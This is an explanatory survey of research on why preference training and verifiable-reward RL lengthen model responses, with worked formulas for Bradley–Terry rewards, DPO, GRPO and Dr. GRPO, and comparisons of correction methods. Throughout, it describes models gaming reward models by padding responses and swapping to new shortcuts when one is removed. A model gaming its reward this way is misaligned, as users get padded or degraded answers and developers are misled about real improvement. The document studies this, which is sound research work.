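Supervised fine-tuning sets the initial length of a model's responses. The responses often grow longer in the next stage, when the model learns from choices that people or AI judges have made between pairs of responses. These choices slightly favour longer responses, a reward model trained on them can exaggerate that preference, and the language model then learns to earn higher rewards by writing more. In several experiments, researchers changed only the labels or the reward and got shorter responses, which shows that these affect length in the models they tested. Most of those models were small and open. Some newer reward models wrongly penalise length instead.

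### How comparisons become a reward

A labeller reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $R(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

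Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. A single label records only which response won, so it doesn't show whether a longer response won because it was more complete or because it only looked more thorough.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every 100 words. One response has 300 words and a quality of 0.5, so it scores 2.0. Another has 100 words and a quality of 1.0, so it scores 1.5. The formula gives the longer, worse response a 0.62 probability of winning. On quality alone, the probability would be 0.38.

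Reinforcement learning can turn a small bonus for length into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually train the model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started as. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the starting model's probabilities and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

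If two responses are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to write either, but one is 100 words longer, the reward model in the example would predict that the longer one wins 62% of comparisons. Under the ideal solution, a model that could write only these two responses would write the longer one 73% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Real training stops short of this ideal, but because it maximises the score, the model can end up favouring length far more strongly than the labellers did.

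### Do people and AI judges prefer longer responses?

In the data that developers use, the preferred response tends to be the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs in a test set from a public collection of Anthropic dialogues. Better content in the longer responses could explain this modest imbalance.

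A more direct test changes one feature of a response, such as its length, and asks people and models which version they prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features of model writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, the researchers took 100 questions that users had asked chat models and had a language model make a response to each one wordier. The model then rewrote the wordy version back into a plain one, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The researchers compared these choices with those of four open reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

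The models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Averaged over all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

The reward models strongly preferred lists, but people liked them too, so the two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs testing list formatting. Unwanted bullet points may therefore come partly from a real human preference, while wordiness seems to come more from the reward models.

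The rewrites changed more than length. In the published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions 30 minutes of daily aerobic exercise and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could prefer the longer one for its details or dislike it for its jargon. The comparison with people is still useful because they saw the same added details.

AI judges can add to the bias at two points, because developers use them both to label training data and to test the finished model. Saito and colleagues drew attention to the bias in labelling in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites that paper as part of the evidence that both models and human annotators often prefer longer responses even when the content is the same. Results from Bharadwaj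 and colleagues suggest that the tendency is weaker in people than in models, at least when the two versions are side by side.

### Following length through training

The founding study of length in preference training is Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They used three collections of comparisons with different kinds of labels:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, labelled by people.
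- Stack has technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and the number of upvotes decides which answer is better. The researchers used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a model wrote. The labels are automatic, because the worse reply came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to further train a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. An AI panel judged each resulting model's responses against the original fine-tuned model's on 500 prompts.

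| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after it | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
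| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On WebGPT, the longer response won only 55.7% of the comparisons, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The researchers calculated this correlation among eight responses to the same prompt and averaged it over prompts, so it is not a result of some questions needing longer answers than others.

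Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, to separate the effect of length from other improvements. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. Almost all of the gain therefore came from responses becoming longer.

The 2% figure is less precise than it looks, because few WebGPT responses after training were as short as the ones before training. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths before and after training overlapped more, and the share rose to 15%. Stack is the exception, with about half of its gain unrelated to length. Its responses were already close to the length limit, so the model had less room to gain by writing more.

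### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that only counts tokens. For a response of length $\ell$ and a target length $L$, the reward was

$$1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when the response hits the target. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As the last two rows of the table show, this reward did about as well as the learned one with the AI panel on all three collections.

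To test whether the panel simply preferred longer text, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write eight responses and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while responses from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern, but on Stack, picking the longest response worked almost as well as training on the length reward.

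So the length reward must have changed more than length, at least on two of the collections. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its responses by describing more. This fits the results without the penalty, where responses on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

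This experiment gives a reason to distrust reward models, because rewards learned from thousands of comparisons did no better on average than a token counter. It also suggests that training for length can add text that judges find useful, so it can't show on its own that the added text was unnecessary.

### Which countermeasures worked

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop the growth in length by changing either the reinforcement learning or the data for the reward model. Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens, followed by the win rate against the model from standard training. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

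| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Tripled penalty for moving away from the start | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rewards rescaled by their recent average and spread | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 (44%) |
| Very long responses left out of training | 127 (48%) | Failed | Failed |
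| Comparisons balanced by length | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched responses added to the comparisons | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Only comparisons the reward model found hard | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

No method worked everywhere, but on WebGPT three of them cut length by 40% to 45% with no significant loss in win rate. The AI panel rated responses of about 130 tokens nearly as highly as those of 230, which suggests that many of the extra 100 tokens were unnecessary.

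Balancing the Stack comparisons was the clearest success. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in token count, the longer answer was preferred half the time. The resulting model's responses were 42% shorter than those from standard training, and shorter even than before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred them 57% of the time. Since the researchers changed only the comparisons, this is good evidence that the length imbalance in the data had caused responses to grow longer.

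Balancing did not always remove the length bias from the reward model. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward model's predictions were on each comparison during training. Most stayed uncertain. The longer response had usually won the comparisons that the model learned to predict confidently, and had usually lost the ones that it confidently got wrong. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn when the other differences between responses are subtle.

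Newer models' responses can lengthen in the same way. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B against a reward model doubled the average length of its responses to a set of difficult chat requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens while still raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. The counts may include reasoning, so the visible text could have grown by less.

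### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons themselves. DPO rearranges the ideal solution given earlier. If training on a reward would lead to certain probabilities, then those probabilities also imply a reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a request, it is

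$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until it predicts the labels. If the labels favour longer responses, the model becomes more likely to write them, as it would if trained with a reward model.

The sum over tokens makes length especially easy to exploit. Suppose training makes every token in a response 1% more probable. Each token then adds about 0.01 to the sum, so the sum is about 1 for a 100-token response and 3 for a 300-token response. The model can fit labels that favour length through tiny changes spread over many tokens, without learning much about content.

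Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to the training objective to counter this. If the objective charges $\alpha$ for each word, and the preferred and rejected responses have $L_w$ and $L_l$ words, the probability that the preferred one wins becomes

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\alpha(L_w-L_l)\right]}}.$$

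The size of each training step is proportional to $1-P$. At the start, both implied rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a $P$ of 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.005 and one response is 200 words longer than the other, $P$ instead starts at 0.73 when the longer response won, and $1-P$ falls from 0.5 to 0.27. When the shorter one won, $P$ starts at 0.27 and $1-P$ rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from a pair when length could explain the win.

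Other remedies adjust for the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues mention SamPO, which corrects for the sum growing with length, and SimPO, which normalises by length and drops the comparison with the starting model.

Zhao and colleagues also provide some of the cleanest causal evidence on DPO. They took 8,000 pairs of responses, replaced the human labels with those of a reward model, and trained on the result. They then repeated this on the same pairs with a reward model corrected for length, so only the choice of winner could differ. With the corrected labels, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 757 characters on average instead of 1,089, and Gemma-2-9B wrote 773 instead of 1,135.

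### Length-controlled evaluation

If an AI judge favours length, a model can rise on a leaderboard by writing longer responses, and its developers may mistake the higher rank for an improvement. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model, added a length-controlled score in 2024 to address this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al.) describes the score.

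The method fits a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, it predicts the log-odds that a model wins on a request as

$$\text{model quality}+\text{effect of the length difference}+\text{difficulty of the request}.$$

After estimating the three parts, the method sets the length effect to zero and recalculates the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the reference's. For example, if quality adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning on a typical request and extra length adds 0.8, the ordinary win rate is 73% and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

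Controlling win rates for length can greatly widen the gap between two models. Kim and colleagues trained one small model with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model corrected for length. The two trained models had win rates of 28.5% and 32.6% before controlling for length, and 19.0% and 37.2% after.

Regression can't separate useful length from padding. If longer responses win because they contain more of what the user wanted, the regression attributes some of their advantage to length, and the corrected score is too low. Length is also only one feature that can sway a judge. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, has a similar control for style.

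Nothing has fully replaced the length-controlled score, and researchers were still using it in 2026. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that this score doesn't show whether correcting for length has made something else worse. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the trained model's own responses.

### Could the longer response simply be better?

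A correlation between length and preference does not prove bias. An answer that warns about a drug's side effects needs more words than one that leaves them out, and most people would want the warning. Zhao and colleagues concede that raters typically prefer thorough explanations with evidence to brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for detail. They doubt that the true correlation between length and human preference is zero.

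Their own measurements are consistent with this. The reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. They interpret the curve as showing the bias, but very short responses often omit something the request needs.

The same doubt applies to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). A standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with response length, although the training data reportedly had no explicit preference for longer responses. The paper's correction reduced this to 0.468, the lowest correlation among the methods compared. It is hard to say whether 0.468 is still too high without knowing how much better the longer responses were.

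Better designs hold the content fixed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add or remove filler, repetition and wordy phrasing, and used a classifier to check that the meaning had stayed the same. They looked for flips, where a reward model changed which of two responses it scored higher only because one had become longer or shorter. In 47% of 49,861 pairs, more than half of the length changes caused a flip. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary data, because they selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Still, if the rewriting preserved the meaning, better content can't explain the flips.

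Another design, used in *One Bias After Another* (2026), holds correctness fixed. It uses school maths questions, whose answers can be very short or very long and still be correct. The paper counts a reward model's length preference as a bias only if wordiness alone can lead the model to prefer a wrong answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a reward model with people on the same rewritten pairs, which also answers the objection that people value the extra text. If they did, they would choose the longer version as often as the model does. The results suggest some bias in the models, but the evidence on length alone is weaker than the averages over all five features imply.

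### Correcting the reward model

Attempts to remove a reward model's bias for length also test whether that bias causes long responses. If it does, a language model trained with the corrected reward should write less. ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture length and the other quality, and uses only the quality output for reinforcement learning.

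ODIN assumes a linear relationship between length and reward. The bias-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues instead trains a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, so it can capture a curve that rises and then flattens. The reward model is then trained to predict the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks because the bias can change as the reward model does.

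Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bands by length and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between bands. They call the result a causal reward model because they want a score that would stay the same if only the length changed. The penalty enforces a weaker condition, since length can still affect individual scores when the distribution is the same in every band. If longer responses are in fact better, the penalty also removes reward they should receive. One version reduces this problem by applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

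Kim and colleagues instead add new comparisons to the training data. When a reward model has chosen a longer response because of its length, they shorten that response without changing its meaning and train the model to prefer the competing response. They also create versions with the same length but worse content and train the model to reject them.

The table compares the trained models with models trained the same way but with an ordinary reward model. Quality is measured by length-controlled win rate. These rates are comparable only between rows with the same model and training, because the two papers used different reference responses.

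| Method | Model and training | Change in length | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −4% | 58.6% → 58.9% |
| ODIN | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | −20% | 57.4% → 58.0% |
| ODIN | OpenLLaMA-3B, reinforcement learning | −50% | 19.0% → 12.2% |
| Bias fitting | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −30% | 58.6% → 62.2% |
| Bias fitting | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | −32% | 57.4% → 59.5% |
| Causal rewards | Llama-3-8B, reinforcement learning | Shown only in plots | Shown only in plots |
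| New comparisons | OpenLLaMA-3B, reinforcement learning | −45% | 19.0% → 37.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' plots, causal rewards gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward with a length penalty, and stronger settings ranked shorter responses higher.

ODIN looks weakest here, but its results come from papers that re-ran it while proposing a rival method. It did better in another test by Zhao and colleagues, which used the reward model to pick the best of eight responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the responses picked using ODIN averaged 512 characters, against 543 for bias fitting and 638 for the ordinary reward model.

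The large quality gain that Kim and colleagues report needs replication. On a standard benchmark, their corrected reward model chose the better response in only 51% of cases, which is close to chance, compared with 49% for the ordinary one. It is unclear how such a weak reward model could double the length-controlled win rate.

Their results also show that excess length can come from supervised fine-tuning. Average length was already high after that stage, and reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model hardly changed it. Training with the corrected reward model cut it almost in half. A reward without a length bias can therefore remove surplus text that the bias did not create, so a successful correction does not prove that the reward originally caused the length.

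### Side effects and overcorrection

Using the reward to shorten responses can make them worse in ways that measuring length doesn't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model with a length penalty of varying strength, running each setting four times. At the strongest setting, responses shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but accuracy on trivia questions with free-form answers fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

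Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the length penalty discouraging hedging. More generally, they argue that removing one shortcut from a reward leads the model to exploit another during training. The experiment used a simple penalty on one small model, so it doesn't show that the more careful corrections have the same effect. But they surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough information to rule this out.

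A correction can also look successful because opposite errors cancel. Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction that adjusts scores after the reward model is trained. Across all requests together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when responses to the same request were compared after the correction, the four newest reward models favoured shorter ones on AlpacaEval, while all five models tested favoured longer ones on school maths problems.

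Some reward models now favour shorter responses without any added correction. *One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness on maths questions, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each reward model. A developer who assumes that a model still favours length and adds a length penalty could end up with answers that are too short.

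## Does training on checkable answers also lengthen responses?

Training on checkable answers often makes a model's total output much longer, although nothing in the reward favours long text. Extra reasoning can raise accuracy, and the training formula can also affect length. But researchers usually include the reasoning when they measure output, and it is unproven that the text a user reads also gets longer.

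### Rewards from a program

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts, the program checks each one, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely.

The best-known example is DeepSeek's reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could check it. It received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for following the required format. The developers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit weaknesses in such rewards during large-scale training.

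This set-up has no judge that could prefer long text, yet the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way directly from a base model, grew longer throughout training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its base model on 500 maths problems. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206.

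### When longer reasoning earns more reward

DeepSeek's developers interpret the growth in response length as the model learning to spend more time thinking. A reward based only on correctness can cause this growth. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its short attempts and 60% of its long ones. The long attempts earn above-average reward, so training makes them more common.

The extra accuracy seems to come from what the added text does rather than from its length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared longer and shorter reasoning that followed the same plan. For reasoning models, length had almost no effect on accuracy on a standard maths test (−0.005). Some models without a reasoning stage benefited from longer working on easier school maths. In some of the reasoning models, successful attempts contained more checking and testing of results, but restating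 and elaborating made no difference in any of them.

Training can't easily separate useful reasoning from repetition, because the program checks only the final answer and every token shares the reward. If a correct solution contains a useful check and three paragraphs of repetition, training reinforces both. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that responses in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work were often no more accurate than its other responses to the same question.

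### How GRPO affects length

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, compares responses to the same question. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the program gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The advantage of a response measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

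Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\rho_{i,t},$$

where $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to the response's token $t$, divided by the probability it gave before the update. This version leaves out a rule that limits the size of each step. A positive advantage makes the tokens in a response more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

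Dividing by $n_i$ spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. If a group has two right answers with a reward of 1 and two wrong ones with a reward of 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

| Response | Length in tokens | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
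| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one. At the point where the short answer ended and the long one went on, training therefore discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing. For right answers, training instead encourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing.

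If the model can't tell at that point whether its answer will be right, the effects cancel. In the example, stopping gets +0.01 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one, and continuing gets +0.001 and −0.001. But the text often contains clues, such as an implausible intermediate result. The model can learn to keep writing when the working has visibly gone wrong and to finish sooner when it has gone well. The formula should therefore mainly lengthen wrong answers.

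### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the token limit used in training, instead of each response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With a constant of 1,000, every token in the example would get +0.0005 or −0.0005, however long its response was.

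To compare the two methods, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on five sets of maths problems.

Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses continued to grow, but Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On the test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. In a similar comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO also added length, which Dr. GRPO reduced.

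Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the correction maintains accuracy, but they show the comparison only in plots. The scores they report for models trained with Dr. GRPO rule out a severe loss of accuracy. With a limit of 3,000 tokens per response, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 38.2% to 51.4% on average across the five tests, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 33.1% to 42.1%. They give no matching scores for the same models trained with GRPO, so these results can't rule out a small loss.

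The experiment is good evidence that the formula affects length, since the model and the problems stayed the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the other division.

This effect probably also doesn't explain most of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length. If it did, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones, but both grew about eightfold. Wrong answers were already about 1.7 times as long as right ones before the training, perhaps because harder problems need more working and lead to more errors. The comparison of growth is rough because training also changed which problems the model got wrong. Still, the similar growth fits better with the model having learned to reason at greater length on every problem.

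The effect extends beyond GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source programs for an older method, proximal policy optimisation, and found that all five divided by response length, although the method's formula does not. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

### Later tests of the length effect

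Later work supports the claim that the effect exists, but not that it is large. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a version of a simpler training method that learned only from right answers with one that also learned from wrong answers. The second version wrote longer responses, which supports the idea that the penalty on wrong answers adds length.

*R$^2$PO* (2026) reports the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average right answer stayed at about 212 tokens, while the average wrong one rose from 281 to 295. This pattern matches the prediction, but the test covered only 100 school maths problems at an early stage of training, so the 5% rise could be chance.

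Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the length effect in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers generally contribute about equally to each update. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately with GRPO and a related method, GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

GSPO also divides by length, so the division alone doesn't determine which way length will change. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule that limits the size of each step. In GSPO this rule discards many more tokens, and more of them come from wrong answers. Right answers then dominate the update, and for right answers the division favours shorter responses. When the researchers cancelled the division by multiplying each response's contribution by its length, responses grew faster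 and accuracy improved. Liu, Chen and colleagues had instead found that removing the division reduced length.

Response length also depends on the choice of training problems. In another experiment, Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train the model only on a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, and its responses became much shorter. When they added harder maths problems, responses grew longer instead. They attribute this to the longer reasoning the maths required.

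*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) instead attributes growth on hard problems to the weaker penalty on long wrong answers, which has more influence when the model gets more answers wrong. This explanation is incomplete because the advantages in each group add up to zero. If three of four answers are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.58 and the right one gets +1.73. A larger number of wrong answers is therefore not enough to make responses longer, and the need for more reasoning may be the better explanation.

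GRPO can also make responses too short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training with ordinary GRPO on questions about sound recordings reduced the average response length almost to zero. The model had apparently learned to answer without any reasoning. If short answers are correct as often as long ones, a reward for correctness does not favor longer responses.

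### Length penalties and their cost in accuracy

Developers can also discourage length directly, usually by adding a length term to the reward for correctness. *DLER* (2025) sets out the general form of this method. The simplest version gives no reward to any response over a fixed limit, even if the answer is right.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested several penalties at different strengths. One of them, ALP, penalises length more on questions that the model finds easy. If $\text{acc}(x)$ is the share of the $G$ attempts at question $x$ that are right, the reward is

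$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is correct}\}-\beta\cdot\text{len}(y)\cdot\max\!\left(\text{acc}(x),\tfrac{1}{G}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.0001$, a 1,000-token response loses 0.09 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, but only 0.02 on one it gets right 20% of the time.

The best version of ALP did not reduce the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base. With ALP, the model scored 24.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with responses of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens when it was trained without a penalty. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because 24.7% is the best result from several penalty strengths on a test of only 30 problems.

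Across many of the models and tests, accuracy rose with response length up to a moderate length, then levelled off or fell. A length penalty strong enough to push responses below that point therefore made them less accurate. For Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, training without a penalty worked as well as training with the best penalty, or slightly better. Developers therefore have to test each model to find the right penalty strength.

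Shortening responses also had a drawback that the average score didn't show. When Nohara and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem, the most common answer was right more often as responses grew longer, even where individual responses had stopped becoming more accurate. Longer reasoning led the model to the right answer on more problems, but it also made single attempts more erratic. A length penalty that helps an application that asks only once could therefore reduce accuracy for one that asks several times and takes the most common answer.

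*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) also suggests that responses can be moderately shortened with little or no loss in test scores. Across six tests, a model trained with GRPO averaged 65.5% with 6,324 tokens. With DAPO, a related method that penalises very long responses, it averaged 66.5% with 4,920 tokens. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, so the penalty may not explain these results. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, shortening responses may even help a model learn, since the reward is then spread over fewer unimportant tokens.

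### Does longer hidden reasoning lengthen the visible response?

The link between longer hidden reasoning and longer visible responses is unproven. Most of the training studies count the reasoning and the answer together, so a response that grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens could still end with the same two-sentence answer. The user reads all of the added text if the model has no separate reasoning stage, but may see none of it if the software hides the reasoning.

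Training on checkable answers could lengthen responses somewhat. The same model writes the reasoning and the response, so a habit of elaborating or double-checking could carry over from the reasoning to the response, as it did when *Ministral 3*'s developers trained chat models on reasoning traces. Longer reasoning also gives the model more material to report. However, a reward for the right final answer doesn't encourage the model to explain that answer to the user at length.

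Later training can also shape the visible response separately from the reasoning. *Ministral 3* describes reasoning models that received preference training after GRPO, with the reasoning removed before the reward model scored each response. Any length bias in that reward model would therefore have applied only to the visible text. If such a model is wordy, the cause could be the preference training rather than the training on checkable answers.

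Long reasoning can end in a short response. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam, and one visible answer was a single number after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that reasons before judging other models' responses. On a standard set of comparisons, each of its judgements took fewer than 100 tokens after the reasoning. Both tasks call for short answers, so these results don't show how often long reasoning ends in a short response in ordinary chat.

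YapBench, a broader comparison, found no consistent effect of reasoning on visible length. Borisov and colleagues ran 14 models with reasoning on and off. Excess length changed by less than 10% in ten models. With reasoning on, three others became briefer, and only Qwen-plus became much wordier.

This comparison has two weaknesses. It uses the same trained model in both modes, so it would not show any wordiness that training had added to both. Turning thinking mode off may also fail to stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that visible reasoning could persist with the mode off, especially on open-ended questions. Text can then move from the hidden reasoning into the response, which could explain why some models on YapBench were wordier with thinking mode off.

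One newer measurement seems to support a link. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) measures the length of final responses separately from reasoning. It compares a method that trains models to reason about a set of principles with one that relies on in-context learning. Final responses were about twice as long with the trained method. Most of the increase came from one Qwen model, and some of the extra length was useful, because models trained this way more often explained their refusals and offered alternatives. The two methods differ in much more than the amount of reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the extra length.

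Some developers already treat the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer as separate problems. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) combined checkable tasks with open-ended ones that another model scored. To prevent overly long answers on the open-ended tasks, it penalised the answer's length separately and required the reasoning to grow if the response did. The paper attributes the risk of long answers to models exploiting the scoring model, not to the reasoning.

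A direct test would be to train copies of one model on checkable answers, with different length penalties applied only to the hidden reasoning. If the visible responses to ordinary requests became shorter along with the reasoning, with no change in quality, that would be good evidence that the two lengths are linked.

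## Do models write less when asked to?

Models usually write less when a prompt asks them to, even if training made their default responses long. They are much less reliable at hitting a specific length, and they sometimes leave out necessary text. A deployer can ask for brevity in general, specify a length, or say what to include and omit, and a model may follow one of these requests but not another.

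### Three ways to ask for less

A model can easily follow a general request such as "be concise" because it doesn't have to count anything. The request only has to make the end token more likely at the points where the response could stop. But "concise" has no fixed meaning, so the response's length still depends heavily on the model's default. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists vaguely applied limits among the "bad strategies" for keeping GPT-5 to a given length, because the model may not treat them as an instruction to write less. This fits the BenchOverflow results, in which the same request to be concise shortened GPT-5's responses much less than the other models'.

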